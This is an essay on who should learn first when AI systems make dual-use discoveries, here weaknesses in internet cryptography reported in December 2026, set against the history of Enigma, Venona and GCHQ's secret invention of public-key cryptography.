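# Who Should Learn First When AI Systems Make Dual-Use Scientific Discoveries

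## The question and the background it needs

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and would not publish their methods. The announcement raised questions that codebreakers and security researchers had faced before about who should learn of such a discovery first, who should learn next, and how long those who know should be allowed to keep it secret.

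A finding of this kind is a dual-use discovery, meaning that it helps both the people who protect a system and the people who attack it. An engineer who learns how an encryption method fails can start replacing it, and a spy who learns the same thing can start reading messages. Whoever learns first gains time, which is valuable because so much depends on encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but this is true only for defenders who hear of the weakness or take advice from someone who has.

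### Who could hear first

The candidates differ in what they could do with a head start.

- The laboratory could keep the finding to itself for a while. It could check the result, guard the model more closely and replace the weak encryption on its own machines. It cannot repair anyone else's. It could also make money from the secret, by betting against assets that depend on the weak method.
- A codebreaking agency could read foreign messages. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also protects classified American networks, and it could spend the same weeks making those safe. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that on December 2 the agency urged operators of the most sensitive classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Outsiders can see advice like that. They cannot see whether the agency is also using the weakness.
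- A civilian standards body could withdraw the weak method and name a replacement. In the United States this is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no codebreaking mission. Secret knowledge fits badly with how it works, though: according to NIST's *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, every step in developing a standard happens in public view.
- Makers of the affected systems could write and ship the repair before attackers know there is anything to attack. For a method in use across the whole internet, "the makers" means browser companies, phone companies, cloud providers and a great many smaller firms, so somebody has to choose which of them to brief. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, was among the chosen in 2026. Its chief executive wrote that the company had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details, in a post that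 Tsai reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).
- Independent experts, mostly academic cryptographers, could test the claim, work out how far the attack extends and explain it to the public. They can do the explaining only if nobody has made silence the price of the briefing. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, wrote of the December findings that those who knew had, as far as Soghoian understood, promised secrecy.
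- Allied governments could protect their own networks and check the first government's account. Most of them have codebreakers too.
- Everyone could hear at once. Then every defender can start work on the same day, including hospitals and foreign firms that no one would have thought to brief, and so can every attacker.

The disclosure sequence is the order in which these parties learn of a finding and the time between each disclosure. They need not all learn the same amount. Some may learn only that a weakness exists, others also which methods it affects, and others also how the attack works. A hospital's technicians can act on a list of methods to replace without seeing how the attack works, but a cryptographer checking the claim needs the full details of the attack.

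### Ciphers, keys and signatures

A cipher is a procedure for making a message unreadable and then readable again. The key is a secret value, in practice a long string of ones and zeros, that controls the procedure. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat ciphers without the key. Its crudest method is brute force, or trying every possible key. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. The Open University says in its teaching material that new mathematical tools may substantially weaken algorithms that people had thought immune to attack.

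In symmetric encryption, the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. The standard method is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. It is fast, but the two parties must share a key before they begin, which is awkward for a shopper and a shop that have never met. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by having the shop publish a key that encrypts messages and keep secret the only key that decrypts them.

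This works because some calculations are easy to do but very hard to reverse. Multiplying the primes 101 and 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding those primes from 10,403 takes longer. According to NIST's explainer, a conventional computer would need billions of years to recover primes hundreds of digits long from their product. The RSA method depends on that difficulty. Elliptic-curve cryptography, a widely used family of public-key methods, depends on a different one. The user starts from a fixed point on a curve and applies an addition rule a secret number of times. Everybody can see the starting point and the end point, but the number of steps between them is very hard to work out. On the P-256 curve, that number is up to 256 bits long.

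Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. People trust them because decades of attempts to solve them have failed. Three months before the December announcement, Pimpale (2026) warned in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI-powered mathematics might succeed.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and no one can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from the fingerprint with a secret key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Phones use signatures to check that a software update is genuine, and browsers use them to check that a bank's website is genuine. An attacker who defeats public-key cryptography can therefore decrypt private communications or forge signatures, as Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)?* explains.

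The replacements already exist because of a separate worry about quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve both the factoring problem and the elliptic-curve problem, so in 2016 NIST asked the world's cryptographers for methods that would resist one. It opened 69 candidates to public attack and released the first three finished standards in 2024. The migration that officials and companies called for in December 2026 would move systems to these post-quantum standards.

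### What "broken" means

Cryptographers use the word "break" more loosely than other people do, applying it even to attacks that nobody could carry out in practice. Schneier, in *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*, defines a break as any weakness exploitable with less work than brute force. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions and somebody finds an attack that takes 2^110, the cipher is broken. The attack is about 260,000 times faster than brute force, but a machine that performed a billion billion encryptions a second would still need about forty million years to complete it.

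Cryptographic strength is usually measured in "bits of security". A system has *x* bits of security if attacking it takes as much computation as breaking AES with an *x*-bit key. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, applied this measure to a rumour circulating on December 5. An elliptic-curve key of *N* bits was supposed to give *N*/2 bits of security, or 128 for a 256-bit key. According to the rumour, a new attack cut this to *N*/3, or about 85, which would reduce the attacker's work by a factor of roughly nine trillion. Cook's rough estimates of the cost of such an attack ranged from $10 million to $1 billion.

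The example rests on hearsay, but it illustrates why the word "broken" means little without the price of the attack. Almost no criminal could afford a $100 million attack, but a large state with one very valuable target could. The price also tends to fall, because later researchers improve on earlier attacks and hardware gets cheaper.

### Recorded messages and slow repairs

When a browser connects to a website, the two normally use a public-key method to agree on a new symmetric key, then encrypt everything else with that key. Someone who records the connection records the agreement along with the data. If that person learns years later how to break the public-key step, they can recover the symmetric key and read the whole exchange. Security people call this strategy "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA's December advice, which Tsai also reproduced, warned that adversaries were already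 collecting encrypted information for this purpose.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca popularised an inequality that describes this timing problem. Let *x* be the number of years a message must stay secret, *y* the years until migration is complete, and *z* the years until an attacker has a working method. If *x* + *y* > *z*, some secrets will come out too early. Suppose medical records must stay private for 15 years, migration takes 10, and an attack arrives in 12. Every record sent under the old encryption before the migration ends will become readable while it still needs to be private, and no later repair will help because the attacker will already have recorded it.

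Forgery is different because nobody can use a method discovered in 2030 to impersonate a bank to a customer in 2026. But signatures are harder to replace. Two computers that both support a new way of agreeing on keys can use it immediately to protect their conversation. A website that adopts a new kind of signature gains little while browsers still accept the old kind, because a forger can still produce the old kind. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication is secure only once no vulnerable "anchors", or keys that devices trust outright, remain. Somebody has to switch off the old method, which cuts off every device that cannot use the new one.

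According to NIST's explainer, a new algorithm can take 10 to 20 years to reach full use after standardisation, partly because companies must build it into their products. Soghoian expected a rushed migration to cost far more than a planned one and to take down important systems.

### Why a mathematical weakness differs from a software bug

A software bug is a mistake in one program. Its maker writes a patch, and the attack stops working on every machine that installs it. A mathematical weakness is a flaw in the method itself, so any program that uses the method is weak even if its programmers made no mistakes. No single vendor can patch that. Everyone who uses the method has to change to another, and those who exchange messages have to coordinate the change. Some bugs also take many companies to repair, such as a flaw in a common processor or a shared protocol, but usually one vendor is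 responsible for fixing a bug.

The other difference is how much outsiders learn just from hearing that a flaw exists. Everyone assumes that large programs contain bugs, so a report of one more gives an attacker little to go on. But when a mathematical method has withstood decades of attempts to break it, every capable group that hears of a successful attack learns that the search is worth the money. With a hint about which method failed, they also learn where to search.

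It is hard to warn people about a weakness without hinting at what it is. On December 2, the NSA gave operators a list of methods to look for in their systems without saying which were weak. The same day, Valsorda concluded from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. Garrett (2026) cautioned in *What do we do with keys?* that a method's absence from the NSA's approved list does not itself mean the method is insecure, because the agency typically recommends only one algorithm in each broad family. Such inferences can be wrong, but they take little effort, and a hostile government can make them as easily as a blogger can.

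### How secrets end, and how to compare them

Security researchers usually handle ordinary bugs through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can repair the flaw and sets a date after which it becomes public. Under state privilege, a government instead claims the right to learn of a finding first and to decide who else may know. (This is different from the courtroom doctrine called the state secrets privilege.) Soghoian cites a Reuters report of December 6, 2026 that the NSA had proposed a "first look" at future findings from the AI laboratories. Constantin (2026) wrote the same day, in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, that the news site Axios had described the agency's oversight of unreleased models as working like "a secret regulatory regime".

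Under either arrangement, the secret can end before anyone wants it to, through rediscovery or leakage. Rediscovery happens when a second party finds the same thing without being told. Leakage happens when others get the knowledge from its holders through theft, talk or defection, or infer it from what the holders do. Four quantities help to compare the cases, which range from wartime codebreaking to the AI discoveries of 2026.

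Time to repair is the period from the first private warning until the people at risk are safe. It can be days for a bug in one company's server or decades for a cipher built into hardware. Urgency shortens it. After the December warning, Cloudflare moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027, according to BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*.

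Time to rediscovery is how long the finding would stay exclusive if nobody leaked it. Researchers have estimated it for software flaws, with widely varying results. If rediscovery takes less time than repair, a rival will make the same discovery while some people are still exposed, even if nobody leaks it.

A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The secret then has about a 95% chance of lasting a year if 50 people know it, and about a 37% chance if 1,000 do. Repair takes many people, so measures that speed it up also tend to make the secret leak sooner.

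The holder's actions during the delay depend on whether it gains more from attack or defence. A browser company gains nothing from leaving its users exposed, but an agency that reads foreign messages may gain a great deal from a slow repair abroad, even while it hurries the one at home. The agency's calculation also depends on how long it expects to be the only one that knows of the weakness. Marin Ivezic, a writer on quantum security whom Tsai quotes, believes that American officials in 2026 chose to protect industry because they expected others to find the same weakness soon.

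## Enigma and Venona, codebreaking secrets kept for decades

For much of the twentieth century, government codebreakers were the first to learn that a cipher had failed, and they told almost nobody. Poland, and later France, Britain and the United States, read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machine. Germany did not find out during the war, and the wider world heard little about it until the 1970s. From 1943, American codebreakers worked on Soviet telegrams in a programme later named Venona. The Soviet Union found out within a few years, but the United States did not make the programme public until 1995.

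### How Poland read Enigma

An Enigma operator typed a message on a keyboard and wrote down the letters that lit up on a panel of lamps. Each keypress sent a current through three rotors, wheels wired to swap each letter for another. A reflector then sent the current back through the rotors by a different route. At least one rotor turned with every keypress, so typing A twice usually lit two different lamps. Someone with an identical machine at the same settings could type in the encrypted text and get the original back.

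The museum at Bletchley Park, the site of Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, counts 1,782,206,400 possible encryptions for the Enigma K, a commercial model from 1927. German army machines also had a plugboard, on which cables swapped pairs of letters before and after they passed through the rotors. Six cables multiplied the number of settings by about 100 billion.

In late 1932 Marian Rejewski, a 27-year-old mathematician at Poland's Cipher Bureau, worked out the wiring of the German military Enigma without having seen one. He wrote equations that treated each rotor as an unknown reshuffling of the 26 letters. French intelligence had bought two months of daily settings from an employee of the German cipher office and passed them to the Poles. Those settings removed enough unknowns for Rejewski to solve for the rest.

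The Poles still had to find each day's settings to read new messages, and a German precaution helped them. The operator chose three letters as the starting position for a message, typed them twice, and put the six resulting letters at the head of the message. The first and fourth letters therefore stood for the same original letter. Suppose one day's messages included one with A first and F fourth, another with F first and K fourth, and a third with K first and A fourth. These letters form a closed chain, from A to F to K and back to A. With several dozen messages, Rejewski could write out the chains for the whole alphabet.

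The plugboard changed which letters appeared in the chains but not how long the chains were, just as renaming the people in a circle does not change its size. The lengths depended only on the rotors, which had 6 × 26³, or 105,456, arrangements. Rejewski and his colleagues Jerzy Różycki and Henryk Zygalski made a card catalogue of the chain lengths for each arrangement. They could then look up the day's rotor settings and leave the plugboard until afterwards.

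### Who heard, and when

Poland kept this secret for more than six years, even from the French, who had supplied the settings. In December 1938 Germany issued two extra rotors, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from six to 60, and the Poles lacked the equipment to search them all. No longer able to use the secret alone, they showed their methods to French and British codebreakers on 25 and 26 July 1939, at a station in the Pyry forest near Warsaw, and promised each country a replica of the machine. Poland had very nearly waited too long, as Germany invaded five weeks later.

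The Poles had also built a search machine, the bombe. The British developed it and then brought in the Americans, who refined it, according to Station HYPO's *The Last Days of the Enigma* (2025). British codebreakers told a visiting American party about Enigma in early 1941, and the two countries agreed to cooperate closely in 1943. That same year Rejewski and Zygalski escaped to Britain. The British assigned them to simpler German hand ciphers and never let them into Bletchley Park, so two of the men who had discovered the secret were shut out under the rules meant to protect it.

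The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. Special liaison units carried it to a short list of senior commanders, who read each message and then gave it back or destroyed it. People on the list were supposed to avoid places where the enemy might capture them. They also needed a cover source, another plausible way they could have learned the same thing, before they acted on a decrypt. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for instance, the British would send an aircraft over it so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. The pilot did not know the real reason for the flight.

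By early 1945 about 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park and its outstations, yet Germany never concluded that the Allies were reading Enigma on a large scale. Most staff knew only their own part of the work. Britain was also fortunate that its counter-intelligence controlled Germany's agents in the country. The Soviet Union had better sources, including John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943 and passed decrypts to Moscow. Bletchley's staff kept the secret from Germany, which mattered most at the time, but Moscow knew it some thirty years before the British public did.

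Even a routine German improvement to Enigma could keep Bletchley from reading messages. When the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boat machines in February 1942, Bletchley could not read most of that traffic for about ten months. A convincing leak about the codebreaking could have cut off its access to every Enigma network at once.

Britain's skill at breaking ciphers did not make its own ciphers safe. By June 1940 Germany could read every British military encryption system except Typex, a machine based on Enigma, according to RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations*. RUSI attributes this partly to bad practice in the armed forces and partly to bad advice from the codebreakers, who recommended whatever they had failed to break. The mathematicians who joined to work on Enigma gave much better advice. This is an early reason not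 to assume that an agency with a secret attack will also be good at defence.

### Silence after 1945

*Postwar disclosures* (2009), a blog page, gives three possible reasons why Britain kept its Enigma codebreaking secret after the war. Winston Churchill asked the recipients of Ultra in May 1945 not to talk about it. He also remembered that publishing Soviet decrypts between the wars had led Moscow to change its ciphers. Finally, the historian David Kahn wrote in 1974 that Britain had collected Enigma machines after the war and sold them to Third World governments, expecting to read their messages.

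The evidence for Kahn's often-repeated story is poor. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* found no source that names the buyers, the models or the dates. Britain had captured about 170 of the some 30,000 machines built, and probably acquired more after the war, so it had machines to sell. But almost none have surfaced in Africa, the Middle East or South America, even though Enigmas now fetch very high prices. ScienceBlogs cites only 30 machines that ended up in Israel and one that a collector has from Argentina. The denials are no better documented. In *Crypto AG and CIA project exposed*, a mailing-list thread, one contributor asserts that no captured machine went to an African colony, but gives no source.

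A few machines may well have changed hands, but nothing shows that Britain had a policy of encouraging others to use them. The story probably survives because something similar happened later. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to governments worldwide. Britain also had a simpler reason to stay silent. Station HYPO reports that East Germany kept using Enigma, on a shrinking scale, until 1955. Any government relying on a similar rotor machine would have kept trusting it while Britain said nothing, whether or not the machine came from Britain.

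The secret came out through countries and people that Britain could not keep quiet. Władysław Kozaczuk described the Polish success in a 1967 book in Polish, which few people in the West read. Gustave Bertrand, the French officer who had passed the German settings to Warsaw, published his account in 1973. Frederick Winterbotham, who had organised the distribution of Ultra, followed in 1974 with *The Ultra Secret*, which reached a mass audience in English. By then historians had spent nearly thirty years explaining Allied victories without knowing that Allied commanders had been reading decrypted German messages. Poland's part was recognised last, partly because Winterbotham described it incorrectly.

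### What earlier disclosures had cost

Churchill had good reason to worry about publicity. In May 1927 British police raided Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London. The government wanted to break off relations with Moscow, but the raid had turned up too little to justify it, so ministers quoted intercepted Soviet telegrams in Parliament and then printed them. The University of Warwick's *The ARCOS raid and the break in Anglo-Soviet relations, 1927* calls this counter-productive, because the Soviets changed their method of encryption. They switched to the one-time pad, which nobody can break if its users follow the rules.

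The German army may have added a plugboard to Enigma because of a leak. The NSA study *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960) describes how Amos Peaslee, an American lawyer, sought proof that Germany had sabotaged the Black Tom munitions depot near New York in 1916. In August 1925 he visited Admiral Reginald Hall, the retired head of British naval intelligence. Hall showed him more than 10,000 German messages decrypted by Room 40, the navy's codebreaking office in the First World War, and Peaslee picked out 264 of them. He filed them in a legal claim against Germany in March 1927. Two weeks later, the German army held an urgent meeting with Enigma's manufacturer about adding a plugboard.

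The NSA says the decrypts caused the change. Its chronology leaves room for doubt, because the manufacturer had applied for a patent on a similar idea in August 1926, months before the German army could have seen Peaslee's file. The study was also written to argue that releasing decrypts does immense damage. Still, the timing is striking, and if the NSA is right, one retired admiral led Germany to add the part of Enigma that strengthened it most.

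Herbert Yardley ran the Black Chamber, an American codebreaking office, until the government closed it in 1929. In 1931 he deliberately disclosed its work in *The American Black Chamber*, which described how his staff had read Japanese diplomatic messages. The book sold 17,000 copies in the United States and almost twice as many in Japan, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Edward Snowden's Forgotten Predecessor*. The NSA's *Herbert Yardley* (2018) says that the book prompted some nations to change their codes, and that no law then made publishing it a crime. But the American and British codebreaking services never trusted Yardley again, according to Nedved (2023) in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*.

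It is less clear how much the book told the Japanese government. Smithsonian magazine's *The Spy Who Exposed the Secrets of the Black Chamber* reports Yardley's claim that his office had deciphered more than 45,000 telegrams, but Kahn, quoted by the history site Bunk, thought Yardley exaggerated his successes. Bunk also reports that Japan had paid Yardley $7,000 before publication, and that the NSA found evidence of the payment in the 1960s. If that is true, Japanese officials may already have known much of the book's contents and learned less from it than the Japanese public did.

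The people relying on the weak codes learned from these disclosures that their messages were not secure. The British and American governments lost intelligence, but their own messages were no less safe, because each country mostly used its own ciphers. Keeping Enigma's weakness secret likewise left mainly Germans exposed. A government that keeps a flaw in today's internet encryption secret leaves its own citizens exposed as well, which limits how far Ultra's success can serve as a model.

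### How Venona worked

American codebreakers faced the one-time pads that Moscow had adopted after 1927. The US Army began studying its collection of Soviet diplomatic telegrams in February 1943 at Arlington Hall in Virginia. Some turned out to be reports from Soviet intelligence officers.

Soviet clerks encrypted telegrams in two steps. They used a codebook to turn each word or phrase into a number, then added random digits from a page of a pad that only the sender and receiver had. If the code number is 4021 and the pad digits are 7758, adding digit by digit without carrying gives 1779. An eavesdropper who sees 1779 learns nothing about the code number, because any code number could produce 1779 with the right pad digits.

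This protection disappears if another clerk uses the same page. Suppose that clerk adds 7758 to the code number 9316 and sends 6064. Subtracting 6064 from 1779, again digit by digit, gives 5715. Subtracting 9316 from 4021 also gives 5715. The pad has cancelled out, leaving the analyst with the difference between the two code numbers, so anyone who can guess one of them can work out the other.

In 1942 the Soviet Union produced thousands of duplicate pads, according to the History News Network. Hatch (2022), in *Venona*, suspects the cause was wartime pressure as the German armies approached Moscow. He adds that the Soviets scattered the duplicates so well that their own clerks did not notice, and that even a page used twice did not guarantee a solution. The analysts had to find matching pages among thousands of telegrams, then work out what the code numbers meant without the codebook.

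Analysts could not read most of the Venona traffic. Benson, an NSA security officer who wrote a public history of the programme, reports that they could read 49% of the messages the Soviet KGB's New York office sent to Moscow in 1944, 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. Over 37 years the programme produced about 3,000 translations, many of them fragments.

### Who knew about Venona

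On 20 December 1946 Meredith Gardner, the programme's main translator, broke into a message from 1944 that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project. William Weisband, a Russian linguist at Arlington Hall and a Soviet agent, stood behind him and watched. Benson (1995), in a classified history that the NSA later released, describes Weisband as a sociable man who wandered from desk to desk, helped colleagues with translations and asked a secretary to show him anything interesting she typed.

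Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who was also working for Moscow, arrived in Washington in October 1949 as his service's liaison with the FBI and the CIA. His job entitled him to summaries of the Venona translations. He learned that investigators were closing in on a spy in the British Foreign Office, Donald Maclean, who fled to Moscow in May 1951. The CIA did not get an official briefing on Venona until 1953.

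Gardner told Benson that he had orders to withhold results from the Navy, the CIA, British codebreakers and even the people at Arlington Hall who supported his work. In 1948, seven people produced the decrypts and translations. Bletchley's staff of thousands had kept Ultra secret from Germany, but Venona leaked from a small section almost as soon as Gardner could read the messages. Germany had no agent at Bletchley, whereas the Soviet Union had years earlier recruited people who later rose into jobs with access. Restricting the work to a few people does little good if one of them is a spy, and it can keep out colleagues who might have noticed the spy.

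Nobody can say exactly how much Weisband gave away. In 1948 the Soviet Union abandoned several systems that the Americans were reading or about to read. Benson thinks Weisband very probably played a part but says none of the changes can be firmly attributed to him. A Navy study at the time found no clear evidence of a leak. Prosecutors never tried Weisband for espionage, but he went to prison for a year for contempt of court after he failed to return to a grand jury as ordered. His former superior Oliver Kirby recalled that the codebreaking agency was content to have Weisband go quietly. The FBI agents on the case did not know about Venona and never interviewed Gardner.

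Secrecy still had a purpose after Moscow had been warned. The Soviets could replace their pads, but as Benson points out, they could not get the old messages back. Those messages held hundreds of cover names that the FBI and its allies were still trying to match to real people, and an announcement would have told the KGB more precisely which agents were in danger. The FBI, the CIA and allied services asked for the work to continue, and it went on until 1980. But the case for secrecy weakened as the spies retired or died, and it hardly applies to the 15 years between the end of the programme and its disclosure.

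Meanwhile, Americans were arguing about Soviet espionage without the best evidence. By 1948, Venona's decrypted messages had shown that Moscow had recruited spies in nearly every major American agency of military or diplomatic importance (Haynes and Klehr, 2017). The public had to rely on testimony from defectors and congressional witnesses such as Elizabeth Bentley, a former Soviet courier. Many people disbelieved her, though the messages bore out much of her account. Courts did not see the messages either. Theodore Hall, a physicist named in the decrypts who had passed atomic secrets to Moscow, never faced charges, apparently in part because a trial would have exposed the programme. People under suspicion, guilty or not, could not challenge the evidence that investigators were using against them.

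*Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996) reports that the first translations were released at a ceremony at CIA headquarters in July 1995, and that some 2,900 messages were public by the following year. The History News Network gives much of the credit to Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had pressed for the release. Top Secret Umbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History* notes that intelligence agencies avoid publicizing their own failures to catch spies, so full accounts appear decades later, if at all. The agencies therefore had a motive for silence unrelated to keeping information from Moscow, and outsiders could not tell the two motives apart.

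## Public-key cryptography, invented in secret and found again

In work that began in 1970, three staff at GCHQ, the British agency that grew out of Bletchley Park, invented public-key cryptography. The agency told only its own people and its closest allies. Unlike the Enigma and Venona secrets, which were about attacking ciphers, this one was about protecting messages. American academics worked out the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1977, but GCHQ did not announce its own work until December 1997.

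### Ellis's proof

By the late 1960s, encryption keys had become a heavy expense for the British armed forces. Clifford Cocks, one of the three inventors, explains in G-Research's *Cliff Cocks on the origins of public key cryptography* (2024) that encryption devices were spreading to lower levels of the military. Somebody had to deliver the keys for each device by hand, store them carefully and destroy them afterwards. According to Singh's *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (1999), the military asked James Ellis, who worked in the section of GCHQ that protected British communications, to look into the problem in 1969.

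Ellis, like everyone else, assumed that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate safely. A 1944 Bell Telephone report changed his mind by proposing that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient knew what he had added and could subtract it. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, written in 1987, Ellis recalls wondering in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could work the same way. He proved within minutes that it could, at least in theory.

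*The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption* (Ellis, 1970) treats a cipher as a huge table that lists an output for every input. Its proof uses three tables, all available to the eavesdropper. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the entry found there. The sender uses that entry to pick a column of the second table, which is then used to encrypt the message. The third table lets anyone who has the secret number reverse the encryption. The first table lists its entries in random order, so an eavesdropper can work back to the secret number only by searching the table. For 100-bit numbers, it would have 2^100 entries, far too many to search but also far too many to build. Ellis stressed that he had shown only that such a system could exist.

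GCHQ's chief mathematician saw no objection to the idea in principle but could not see how to make it work. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) reports that several studies over the next three years also failed to find a way. Cocks joined GCHQ in September 1973, fresh from studying number theory. About six weeks later his mentor described the problem to him, and he solved it in half an hour. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says it helped that he had not realised how many people had already tried.

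### Cocks's method with small numbers

The recipient chooses two prime numbers, such as 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33. To send the number 4, the sender raises it to the power 33, divides the result by 33 and keeps the remainder.

The sender doesn't need to work out 4^33 in full. 4^5 is 1,024, which is one more than 31 × 33, so dividing it by 33 leaves a remainder of 1. Since 4^33 is (4^5)^6 × 4^3, it leaves the same remainder as 4^3. 4^3 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31, and the sender transmits that number.

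The recipient now needs an exponent that undoes the power of 33. To find it, the recipient subtracts one from each prime and multiplies the results, giving 2 × 10 = 20, then looks for a number whose product with 33 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 20. The number 17 works, because 33 × 17 = 561. The recipient then raises 31 to the power 17 and divides by 33. Because 31 is two less than 33, this leaves the same remainder as −2^17, or −131,072. That number is 4 more than a multiple of 33, so the remainder is 4, which is the message.

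An eavesdropper sees 33 and 31. To calculate 17 the way the recipient did, they would first have to split 33 into 3 and 11, which is easy here but not when the primes are hundreds of digits long. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) describes a slightly different way to decrypt that takes less computing. The recipient does one small calculation for each prime and combines the answers. Here, 31^7 leaves 4 when divided by 11, and 31 leaves 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 that fits both is 4.

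In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the RSA method, which lets the recipient choose the public exponent. Cocks had fixed it at the product of the primes. In the example with primes 3 and 11, the exponent can be any number that shares no factor with 20, such as 7. Then 4 encrypts to 16, because 4^7 divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 16. The secret exponent is 3, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is one more than 20, and 16^3 = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4. With real keys, a small public exponent makes encryption much faster than raising the message to a power hundreds of digits long. Ellis calls the differences superficial, since Cocks's method is RSA with one particular exponent.

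The same arithmetic can produce a digital signature. If the fingerprint of a file is 4, the holder of the secret exponent 17 can calculate 4^17, which leaves a remainder of 16. Anyone can then raise 16 to the public power 33 and get back 4. Cocks's numbers allowed this in 1973, but *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) reports that the British group did not think of digital signatures.

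### Williamson's method

Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, did not believe the method could work. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a mistake, but found a second method instead. *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974) describes how two sides can pass a message back and forth three times, each adding and later removing its own encryption.

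Later that year he thought of a simpler method. Both sides know a base and a modulus, say 3 and 17. One side picks the secret number 6 and sends the remainder when 3^6 is divided by 17, which is 15. The other picks 7 and sends the remainder for 3^7, which is 11. The first side then raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and both get a remainder of 8 after dividing by 17. They can use this number as a key, although neither has sent it. An eavesdropper who knows 3, 17, 15 and 11 has to work out one of the secret powers, which is very hard with large numbers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, of Stanford University, published this method in November 1976.

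### Who knew, and why nobody used it

GCHQ shared Cocks's method with its intelligence allies. Singh writes that the NSA knew of the British work by the early 1980s, but the agency must have known earlier, because Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption* describes an NSA memorandum of 15 October 1976 that discusses Williamson's top-secret 1974 paper. Admiral Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, later claimed that his agency had discovered public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999) reports that nobody has substantiated this claim, and suggests that the British had probably shared their ideas with American colleagues.

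GCHQ seriously considered building a system. Cocks told Chalkdust that it would have needed special hardware and would still have been very slow, so he thinks the agency was right to reject it as too expensive. Saving money had been the point of the research. Williamson was more hopeful. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (August 1976), he guessed that a small computer of the time would take about five minutes to agree on 1,600 bits of key. He thought special hardware could easily reach the speed of a telegraph, and that existing technology was good enough to build it.

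Cocks's 2008 talk also mentions a concern about authentication. If an impostor sends the number 33 and claims to be the intended recipient, the person writing the message will encrypt it in a way the impostor can read. Digital signatures help because someone both sides trust can sign a statement of who owns which key.

Williamson also wrote that he had come to doubt the whole theory because he had no proof that his method was secure, and he asked for help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell points out that Williamson could ask only mathematicians with security clearance, whereas an academic could have asked the best mathematicians anywhere.

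Schneier argues that GCHQ failed to see the value of its invention because soldiers communicate within a hierarchy and rarely need to exchange secrets with strangers. That may explain why the agency overlooked online shopping. But Schneier also claims, wrongly, that the British did not think of using the invention to manage keys. Ellis's 1970 report describes setting keys remotely as a "very profitable use" for such a system.

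### How long the lead lasted

Diffie and Hellman presented the general idea of public-key cryptography at a conference in June 1976, before they had a working method. Each British finding had a public counterpart within seven years.

| Finding | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | about 6½ years |
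| A method based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | about 3½ years |
| Two sides agree on a key in public | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | about 2 years |

Williamson did not write up his simpler method until August 1976, so GCHQ had it on paper only three months before the public did.

GCHQ misjudged how close the academics were. Ellis read the June paper and wrote in a classified report that July that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme work. According to Bomgardner, they had found a way by the following month. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while the public researchers took ten months to get from the general idea to RSA. More people could work on the problem once it was public, but luck also mattered, since Cocks might have solved it in 1970 if somebody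 had asked him.

In *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002), Hellman recalls that colleagues advised him against working on cryptography, saying that the NSA had spent huge sums on it for decades and would classify anything good he found. Researchers rediscovered public-key cryptography even though the agencies' reputation might have discouraged them.

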